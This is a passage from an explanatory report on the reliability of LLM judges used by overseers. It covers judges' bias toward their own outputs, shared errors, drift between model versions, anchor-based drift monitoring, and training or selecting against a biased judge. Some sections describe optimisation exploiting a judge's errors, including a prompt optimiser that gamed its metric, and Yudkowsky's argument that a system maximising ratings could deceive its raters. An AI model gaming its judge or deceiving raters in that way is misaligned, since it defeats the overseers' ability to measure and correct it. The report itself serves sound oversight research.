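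In biology, the raw verdicts favoured the wrong model with high confidence, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The shared correction attributed Gemma's low pass rate to low accuracy, which it estimated at 24% when the true figure was 77%. The problem was clear from the diagnostics, with $J$ at 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma and an interval for $\Delta J$ well away from zero. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels for each model no longer favoured the wrong model with confidence, but its interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was better.

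PPI++ ranked the right model first in biology but exaggerated its lead, which may be due to an unlucky split of the questions. When $J$ is close to zero, PPI++ is little more than the average of the calibration labels, and Gemma seems to have done better on the calibration questions than on the rest. The PPI++ estimate was almost the same, +13.7, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, which fits this explanation because both judges used the same split.

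Mathematics is the more worrying case, because the diagnostics looked acceptable. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, $J$ was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, and the interval for $\Delta J$ comfortably included zero. Although the models were practically tied, the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's sensitivity was 4 points lower for Gemma 3, which was too small a gap to detect with the available labels but produced an error of about 5 points in the correction formula.

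Looking at the error rates separately would have caught some of these failures. In engineering, the interval for Mistral Large's $\Delta J$ included zero, but its specificity was 64% for Gemma and 80% for Qwen, a statistically significant difference. In mathematics, its sensitivity also differed by a statistically significant amount.

The raw result in law was accurate only by luck. Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct. It overstated both models' accuracy by 39 percentage points, so the errors cancelled when the two were compared.

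### Judges that favour their own outputs

Such differences may arise because judges favour their own outputs or those of related models. There is direct evidence of this favouritism elsewhere, but it doesn't explain the biology result, where Gemma 4 31B was harsher on Gemma 3's correct answers than on Qwen's.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often 12 judges wrongly passed failures by different models, using tasks where a program could check each requirement. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, most judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 1.8 times as often, and GPT-5 did so 20 times as often. GPT-5 must therefore have wrongly passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures, so an overseer who had calibrated it on those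 models would have thought it an excellent judge. On a set of simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios were much closer to 1, and only two were statistically significant.

GPT-5 is good at programming, so its mistakes may be harder to catch. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 within the groups that contained its failures.

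Newer models show the same tendency on questions whose answers no program can check. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

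When a judge ranks its own answers, it is important to compare its rankings with other judges' rankings of the same answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them first overall, and the gap between its rankings and theirs was only 0.97 places. But this comparison can't show which judge is right, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions.

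A judge's bias can also look different in its scores than in its rankings. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It scored all the answers severely, which hid its preference for its own in the scores.

### Preference or difficulty?

Some apparent self-preference comes from confusion. A model that gets a question wrong often can't recognise the right answer either, so it may vote for its own wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge voted for the replacement. This comparison removed 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.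 On one benchmark, though, Gemma 2 9B was still 23 points more likely to vote for its own inferior answer than for another model's.

For an overseer, though, a judge's confusion is as harmful as its favouritism. A model makes its mistakes on the same questions it judges poorly, so its specificity is lower on its own outputs whether the cause is confusion or favouritism. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues helps to explain the error, but the overseer has to correct all of it.

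Style seems to account for much of the remaining preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families of open-weight models. Each judge gave its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Each also predicted its own family's text better, assigning each word or word fragment about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%.

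If judges prefer their own outputs because the writing is familiar, the preference should disappear when there is no writing to recognise. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then score one another's choices. After adjusting for the quality of the choices and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, they found no overall preference for a judge's own selections.

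However, judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own than when told it was another model's, whether or not the label was true. But in Ansari and colleagues' experiment, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. Hiding authorship is a sensible precaution, but it does not solve most of the problem.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

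Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would predict. They then had nine judges mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

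A bias that differs between models can reverse their ranking. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 51%.

A judge that compares an answer with its own accepts any mistake that the two models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Two models from different companies, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, as on panels of judges.

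Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against true answers separately for every model it judges.

### Stronger models make less visible mistakes

A judge that reads a solution instead of comparing final answers can err in the opposite direction and be too generous to strong models. Gupta and Joshi cite an example from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models solved problems and judged one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B, a stronger model.

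Zhou and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop isn't simply due to strong models failing on harder problems. They attribute it to stronger models' tendency to make an early error, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, whereas weaker models contradict themselves or make other visible slips. A separate LLM check confirmed that obvious slips became rarer as models improved.

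The two figures come from different models, not from one model before and after training, and the stronger model belongs to the judge's own family, which could explain part of the drop. But the same pattern appeared with nearly every judge, and in general knowledge and logic as well as mathematics, so the strength of the model being judged clearly matters. Judges also accepted correct solutions slightly more often from stronger models, but this change was much smaller.

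A fall in specificity this large would make a shared correction very inaccurate. Suppose the judge passes 95% of correct solutions from both models, and an overseer calibrates it on Llama, where $J$ is 0.63. If Qwen3 solves 70% of the problems, the judge passes 91% of its solutions, and the shared correction raises this to 94%. The overseer would conclude that Qwen3 fails on 6% of the problems, when it actually fails on 30%.

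### What the checks cost

One check needs no human labels. The overseer has several judges assess the same models and asks whether any judge supports one model more than the other judges do. Awuni and colleagues describe the support that judge $j$ gives to candidate $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from that particular judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others mixes the two terms. That calculation made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi unbiased. Comparing different judges' support for the same candidate removes $b_c$, and both families then showed the same bias of 7.6 points.

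This check can't detect an error that all the judges share, such as passing a strong model's well-disguised mistakes. To detect shared errors, the overseer needs labels on outputs from each model, though a small number will reveal a large mismatch. With 50 correct answers from each model, an overseer would almost certainly have noticed the 24-point difference in sensitivity in Fiedler's biology test.

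Ruling out a harmful mismatch takes far more labels. For a judge with a specificity of about 0.7, measuring the difference in specificity between two models to within 5 points takes about 650 bad outputs from each. If half of the outputs are bad, people have to label about 1,300 per model to find them. Those labels would be enough to measure each model's pass rate to within 3 points without a judge. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warnings and considers an interval for $\Delta J$ that includes zero necessary but not sufficient for sharing.

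It is usually better to divide the labels between the models and use PPI++ than to apply a shared correction. Suppose an overseer has 200 labels and 1,000 verdicts on each of two equally good models, with the judge from the earlier example. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the shared correction estimates the difference between the models with a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 5.7 for PPI++ with 100 labels per model. But once the judge's specificity differs by more than about 5 points between the models, the shared correction has the larger expected error, and 200 labels are far too few to tell whether the specificity differs by that much.

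Sharing makes more sense when an overseer repeatedly evaluates the same few models on new tasks of the same kind. The overseer can then do one thorough check and use its results over many rounds, though any new model would need its own check.

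## When the judge changes over time

An overseer who measures a judge's bias once and reuses the same correction for many rounds assumes that the judge will keep making the same mistakes. But the company that provides the judge can update or withdraw the model, and the overseer's staff can reword the grading prompt or adopt a stricter policy. The mix of tasks can also change, so that the same judge grades more of the outputs it gets wrong. After any of these changes, the overseer is still applying a correction based on the earlier measurement.

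### Changes behind a fixed name

Overseers usually reach a judge through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the provider's computers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints every hour for over four months. They sent each model a single letter and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next words. At six of the ten providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and some changes may not affect a judge's verdicts. But a year of hourly checks costs about 14 cents, so overseers can cheaply learn when to examine a judge more closely. The method's main limit is that most endpoints don't reveal these probabilities.

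Unannounced updates have already distorted published results. Perspective API is a Google service that scores text for toxicity. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 99,000 prompts that the service had first scored in 2020 or earlier. The number it rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time. Thirteen toxicity rates changed, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. HELM had scored different models with different versions of the service, so the service's errors no longer cancelled out when comparing models.

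A judge can also disappear. Google will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to a replacement, according to the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 61 papers that had used it to evaluate language models. After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new model the way those papers did.

### New versions of the same judge

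Announced upgrades also change scores. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Brazilian essays, and all five differed in severity by more than chance would explain. On the 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally able year groups would therefore give the second group much lower scores.

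*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and subtracting a constant removed most of the change in its average. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no constant can correct the change. Mistral Small 3.2 wrote a specific justification for each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score, which no correction can repair, as with scores stuck at the top of a scale.

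Replacing an old version with a new one also changed between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Much of that was noise, because running the same version twice also changed the selection. The upgrade itself added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

The effect of rewording a prompt can depend on the judge's version. When Zhang and Yang reworded the grading prompt without changing its meaning, Mistral Small 3.2's scores spread out again, though not as widely as the old version's. The same rewording had no effect on the old version, so a team that tests a prompt on one version needs to test it again on the next. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* warns that teams often treat prompt edits as harmless tidying, even though editing a judge's prompt can change an evaluation's conclusions.

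Some upgrades make little difference to a judge's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four successive MiniMax models on four sets of judging tasks. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But an old correction can become invalid even when accuracy is stable, because a judge can become better at recognising good outputs and worse at recognising bad ones.

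### What a stale correction does

Suppose an update lowers the specificity of the judge in the earlier example from 0.7 to 0.6, while its sensitivity stays at 0.9. If half of the outputs are good, its raw pass rate rises from 60% to 65%. An overseer who doesn't know about the update still applies the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old error rates:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.65 + 0.7 - 1}{0.6} = 58.3\%.$$

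The corrected rate was 50% before the update, so the overseer would report an improvement of 8.3 points when nothing had improved. The raw rate moved by only 5 points, but dividing by $J$ magnified the change. Using error rates from the judge's old version causes the same error as borrowing another model's error rates.

| True pass rate | Raw rate before the update | Raw rate after | Corrected with the old error rates |
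|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 65% | 58.3% |
| 75% | 75% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| 90% | 84% | 85% | 91.7% |

The stale correction is still better than none at a true rate of 50%, but it is worse at 75%, where the raw rate is 2.5 points too high and the corrected rate is 4.2 points too high. For this judge, the stale correction increases the error whenever the true rate is between 70% and 85%.

The update shifts the PPI++ estimate less. With 200 old labels and a weight of 0.52, the estimate would move from 50% to 52.6%. But because PPI++ relies on the old labels, it would also miss much of a real change in quality.

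### Rescoring outputs that already have labels

When only the judge changes, the overseer can estimate the new version's error rates by running it on the old calibration set, without collecting new human labels. Sunkavalli simulated this for the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Estimating each version's offset from 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If the tasks have changed, the overseer has to collect labels on the new ones.

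Overseers can detect a change in the judge without human labels by having the new version rescore a fixed set of outputs and comparing its scores with the old version's. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays detected each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift in the study, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays to detect.

Testing the judge on the same outputs each time makes the comparison more precise. Suppose specificity appears to fall from 0.7 to 0.6 between two samples of 100 bad outputs. If the samples are different, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. If they are the same 100 outputs and only 20 verdicts change, 15 from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

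A low-noise judge is much easier to monitor. An overseer would need to rescore about 16 outputs to have about an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift in Judge A's offset, and about 250 for Judge B, which has four times the noise. These figures assume that the noise is independent between versions. If both judges can change without warning, Judge A's low noise is therefore an advantage, even though its correction can go out of date. Judge B has no correction, but an update can still give it a bias, which would take longer to detect because of its noise.

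Zhang and Yang recommend auditing a new version of the judge with about 200 calls before adopting it. If the new version gives most outputs the same score, the overseer shouldn't use it. If the ranking of outputs has changed by more than it does between two runs of one version, the overseer should rescore the older outputs or keep the old version. If the only change is that many outputs have crossed the pass mark, recalibration is enough.

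Zhang and Yang tried the rule on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and it recommended recalibration. On a wider set of proposals, the two versions gave opposite pass/fail verdicts 33% of the time, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. The evidence for the rule is still thin, because they chose its thresholds after seeing data from their main study and then tested it on only two more pairs of judges.

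### Finding out whether the judge or the system changed

An audit works when the overseer knows an update is coming. If scores fall without warning, the judged system may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell these two causes apart while the system is running.

In Li's set-up, a cheap judge scores every output and a stronger one scores a sample. A monitor raises a "system alarm" if quality seems to have fallen on any topic. The overseer also keeps some old outputs with human labels, called anchors. After every few new outputs, the current version of the stronger judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. The system can't alter the anchors, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed.

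With the judge's score $y$ and the human label $h$ both on a scale from 0 to 1, Li converts the gap between them to

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}.$$

A $g$ of 0.5 means the judge matches the label, and a lower value means it is stricter. The baseline, $g_0$, is the average of $g$ over all the anchors when monitoring begins. Bias already present at that point doesn't cause an alarm, because the test detects only changes from the baseline.

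The method then places imaginary bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each rescored anchor, a bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies the current stake by

$$1 + \lambda(g_0 - g).$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda$, depends only on earlier results and is capped so that the stake never goes below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, $g$ averages $g_0$ and the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair and the stake doesn't tend to grow. If the judge has become stricter, $g$ is usually below $g_0$ and the stake tends to grow. The stake on a second bet, with the sign reversed, tends to grow if the judge becomes more lenient.

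For example, suppose $g_0$ is 0.5 and the judge becomes 0.2 points stricter, which lowers $g$ to 0.4. With $\lambda$ set to 1, each anchor that shows exactly this gap multiplies the stake by 1.1, so the stake would pass 100 after 49 such anchors. Real scores vary, so passing 100 usually takes longer at this bet size.

A large stake is evidence of change because a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. If more than 1% of such gamblers reached £100 and stopped, the average gambler would end up with more than £1, which is impossible with fair bets. This holds however long they play, so the overseer can check the stake after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1%. One of Li's datasets has five grading criteria, each with a bet in both directions. The alarm sounds when any of the ten stakes reaches £100, so the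 total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

An ordinary significance test raises too many false alarms when it is repeated this often. A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single check, and each further check adds another chance of a false alarm. Li applied a standard test to the most recent anchor scores and repeated it after each new one, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry. The test raised an alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, which is the chance of at least one false alarm in 27 independent tests at the 5% level.

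The last step compares the times of the two alarms. If the anchor alarm sounds before the system alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it, the method attributes the problem to the judge. It attributes the problem to the system only if the anchor alarm has not sounded by the end of that waiting period.

### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, changing the judge after the first 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored slightly more leniently. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five outputs, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated chatbot answers, and in 50 of 60 runs on a set of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 7% of runs on each dataset.

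The 60 runs repeat a single change of judge with different random draws, so they don't show that the method would detect 60 different updates. In Li's comparison with other tests, the detection rate is 97%, apparently because two of the 60 alarms sounded before the change. Detection was slow, with a median delay of about 500 outputs. The method didn't attribute the change to the system in any run, but its system alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge couldn't have set it off.

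A stricter judge is a harder test for the method because it makes a healthy system look worse. Li told Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the lower score when unsure between two. In 60 runs only the judge changed, and in another 60 the system also became worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of the 120 runs with a waiting period of 300 outputs, compared with 91 with a waiting period of 50. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, it was correct in all 120 runs.

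The method can recognize a change in the judge only if the anchor alarm goes off soon enough. With 50 anchors and infrequent rescoring, the system alarm usually went off much earlier than the anchor alarm, and the method wrongly attributed the shift to the system in 48 of 60 runs with a simulated shift in the judge's scores. The evaluation also counted "judge" as the correct answer when both the judge and the system had changed, so a real decline in the system can go unnoticed until the overseer has recalibrated the judge.

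False alarms occurred in only 2 of 60 runs with no change. The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every output, and anchors accounted for less than a third of that cost.

### What fixed anchors miss

Anchors show how a judge treats old outputs, but its errors on new ones may differ. Zhang and Yang measured version changes on 48 anchors and on a wider pool of proposals.

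| Version change | Shift on the anchors, in standard deviations | Shift on the wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |

Some of these differences may come from the units, since scores on the anchors and the pool can have different spreads. But the choice of task clearly matters. Mistral Small 3.2 gave nearly all the proposals the same score but could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

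Changes in a judge can also cancel out when averaged. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. A test of the average gap would detect little of this. Li pools anchors across topics, so a judge that changed only on coding questions would be harder to detect. An overseer could track each topic separately, but would need more anchors.

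A change in the mix of outputs doesn't affect the anchor scores. If Judge A is more lenient on long answers and a chatbot starts writing shorter ones, measured quality falls even though neither the judge nor the true quality has changed. With the anchor scores unchanged, an overseer using Li's rule could wrongly blame the system. To notice the mistake, the overseer needs human labels on a random sample of recent outputs.

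Anchors can also leak into a new judge's training data. The judge might then reproduce the human labels on the anchors while making its usual mistakes elsewhere. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%, though recognising a proposal doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. Sunkavalli found no sign that judges had memorised the public essays, but considers the test weak. Keeping the anchors private reduces the risk, although the provider still sees them whenever its model rescores them. A system trained against the judge can also find new outputs that fool it, even if the judge's scores on the anchors don't change.

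Human standards can change as well. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, along with one idea repeated in both. Their ratings of the repeated idea shifted between rounds. If an overseer's experts shift in the same way, the labels on old anchors no longer represent their current judgement. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

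### How exam boards handle rater drift

Testing organisations have long had the same problem with human markers. When they reuse an essay question, they need to know whether the current markers are as strict as the previous ones. Donoghue and Sgammato's *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* describes trend scoring, in which the current markers rescore a sample of old answers. NAEP, the US government's national school assessment, uses old answers both to qualify new markers and to monitor them during marking. When new types of answer appear, it adds notes to the scoring guide for future markers. An overseer can likewise add anchors for new kinds of output.

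*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that the usual statistics for comparing old and new scores can mislead because of how the old answers are selected. Suppose scores average 7 out of 10 with a reliability of 0.8, and an organisation re-scores equal numbers of answers at each score from 1 to 10. The selected answers originally averaged 5.5. Some of the low scores were partly bad luck, so equally strict markers would give these answers an average of 5.8 the second time and would seem to have become 0.3 points more lenient. With Judge B's reliability of 0.2, the false shift would be 1.2 points. An overseer can avoid this by selecting old answers at random or by their human labels, not by the old judge's scores.

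Human drift can be very small in a well-run programme. A study summarised in Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that markers' drift over several years changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. In Sunkavalli's essay scoring, a single upgrade from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 moved scores by 13% of the scale. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the students' final scores combine many questions.

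Replacing a human reviewer can be as disruptive as replacing a model. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that interviews job applicants. A second reviewer joined partway through and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches, which hid most of the agent's improvement. Because both reviewers had scored those batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate the difference and remove it. The adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over five months.

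They also give a formula for how long an evaluation stays useful. If an estimate starts with variance $P_0$ and unrecorded changes add variance $q$ each week, its uncertainty reaches a difference of size $D$ after

$$\frac{D^2 - P_0}{q} \text{ weeks}.$$

For the interviewing agent, the answer was about five weeks, with $D$ set to the largest change seen between releases. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes.

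The same formula applies to a judge's offset. With 50 human labels, Judge A's estimated offset has a variance of 0.005. If the offset drifts by a typical 0.05 points a week and the overseer cares about differences of 0.2 points, the estimate stays usable for (0.04 − 0.005)/0.0025, or 14 weeks. For Judge B, the same 50 labels give a variance of 0.08, which is already above 0.04, so the estimate is too uncertain from the start. Updates usually shift the offset suddenly rather than gradually, so an overseer should also recheck the judge whenever its version or prompt changes.

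## Selecting and training against a judge

An overseer can use a judge's verdicts to choose outputs as well as to measure them. The simplest way is to have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Training changes the model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. Selection and training both depend on how the judge ranks outputs, so a bias that is the same for every output does no harm. A bias that varies between outputs can do more harm than it does in measurement, because selection and training favour the outputs that the judge overrates.

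### Picking the best of 16

Suppose a model writes 16 candidate answers to a question, and their true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 16 is on average 1.77 points better than a typical candidate, but an overseer with a noisy judge won't always pick it. If the noise also follows a bell curve, the expected gain from taking the highest-scoring candidate is

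$$1.77 \times \sigma_q\sqrt{\lambda},$$

where $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. The gain is 1.58 for Judge A and 0.79 for Judge B. Judge A's offset of 1.5 isn't in the formula, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. The overseer therefore needs no human labels to use Judge A this way. With Judge B, the overseer would have to choose from nearly 3,000 candidates to do as well as Judge A does with 16. If 3 of Judge B's 4 units of noise variance repeat on every run, scoring each candidate 16 times raises its gain only to 0.88.

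The winning score overstates the winner's quality, because a candidate usually wins partly because noise raised its score. Judge A's winner scores 1.97 points above the average candidate, and 1.58 of those points reflect a real advantage. Judge B's winner scores 3.95 points above average, but only 0.79 of those points are real. Multiplying the winner's lead over the average by the judge's reliability corrects for this on average, as it does for any other score.

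With a pass/fail judge, the usual method is to keep generating answers until one passes, as Netflix does. In the earlier example, 75% of the answers that pass are good, and more retries don't raise that share. An overseer with a graded judge can raise it by setting a stricter pass mark. The limit on that share then depends on how many good answers still pass when the mark is strict enough to stop almost all the bad ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that small-scale tests can't predict this limit.

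### When the bias varies between candidates

Suppose Judge A also adds $\gamma$ points to a score for each standard deviation by which the answer is longer than average. If length has nothing to do with quality, picking the best of 16 changes the two by

$$\text{quality: } \frac{1.77}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \text{length: } \frac{1.77\,\gamma}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \sigma_s = \sqrt{1 + \gamma^2 + 0.25}.$$

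With $\gamma = 1$, the answer Judge A chooses is 1.18 points better than average and 1.18 standard deviations longer. That gain is still larger than Judge B's 0.79, and would be until $\gamma$ reached about 1.9.

If longer candidates tend to be worse, the biased judge can do worse than random choice. With a correlation of −0.5 between length and quality and a $\gamma$ of 2.5, the answer it chooses is on average 0.2 points worse than a random one. Judge B's errors are unrelated to quality, so at worst it chooses at random. An overseer who has estimated $\gamma$ can correct for length by subtracting the points added for it before choosing.

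A rare error can be worse than a common one, because generating more candidates makes it more likely to appear. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a phrase that makes Judge A rank it above every answer without the phrase, regardless of quality. Among 16 candidates, the phrase appears about 15% of the time, and the expected gain falls from 1.58 to 1.35. Among 500 candidates, the phrase almost always appears, and the expected gain falls from 2.7 to about 1.0. An audit of 50 random outputs would probably not include the phrase.

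Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes this happening with prompts. An LLM judge rated code quality from 1 to 5, and a second LLM repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, keeping whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the software recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

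In another of Wahi's cases, a single wrong reference label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules so that its answers would match the label. Wahi concludes that optimisation moves towards a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. The cases come from one developer's systems, so they show that this happens but not how often.

### The argument that models learn predictable errors

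An overseer can correct Judge A's errors because they are regular, but regular errors are also dangerous to train on, as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings has to include the errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly and then maximised them would favour outputs that the raters wrongly score highly, and one way to get such ratings is to deceive the raters. The same argument applies to an AI judge with a consistent bias, but not to one whose errors are pure noise, because a system can't learn to predict noise.

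One reply is that neural networks can learn well from very bad labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 in every 101 labels were right, compared with about 10 if all had been random, yet the best network still recognised over 90% of new digits. The wrong labels were spread across the different digits, so they mostly cancelled out and left a small but consistent signal from the right ones. Training needed more data as the noise increased.

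They also tested patterned errors, where some wrong digits were more common than others. Accuracy held up as long as the right label was at least slightly more common than any single wrong one, and fell when the most common wrong label became as common as the right one.

That condition limits the reply, because a network trained this way learns the most common label for each kind of image. If raters called most 1s 7s, it would learn to call them 7s. Yudkowsky's argument is about cases where the raters' usual verdict is wrong, and the experiment excluded those cases. Rolnick and colleagues also made the errors depend only on the digit, not on the particular image, and assumed nobody was choosing the errors to do damage. A classifier is also tested on images someone else has chosen, whereas a model trained against a judge produces the outputs it is judged on, so it can move towards the cases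 the judge gets wrong.

Some evidence suggests that models don't copy every regular error. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoid some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires a system that learns the ratings perfectly and maximises them without limit, which current training doesn't produce. Experiments on today's models can test only the first part of the argument, that training picks up regular errors.

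Human labels may contain systematic errors that nobody has looked for. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could change which answers raters prefer. If the same conditions pushed most raters in one direction, they would bias the labels and not just add noise.

For example, suppose rested raters choose the more soothing of two answers 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, 58% of all labels will favor the soothing answer, however many the developer collects. The raters might also agree with one another, in which case checking their agreement wouldn't reveal the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this effect as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it.

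### Random errors in training

Most of the experiments on this question use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker passes or fails each one. The checker may be an AI judge, a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, or a set of tests for computer code. A common training method, GRPO, converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

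$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}},$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Subtracting the mean removes any constant bias, so Judge A's offset is as harmless in training as it is in selection.

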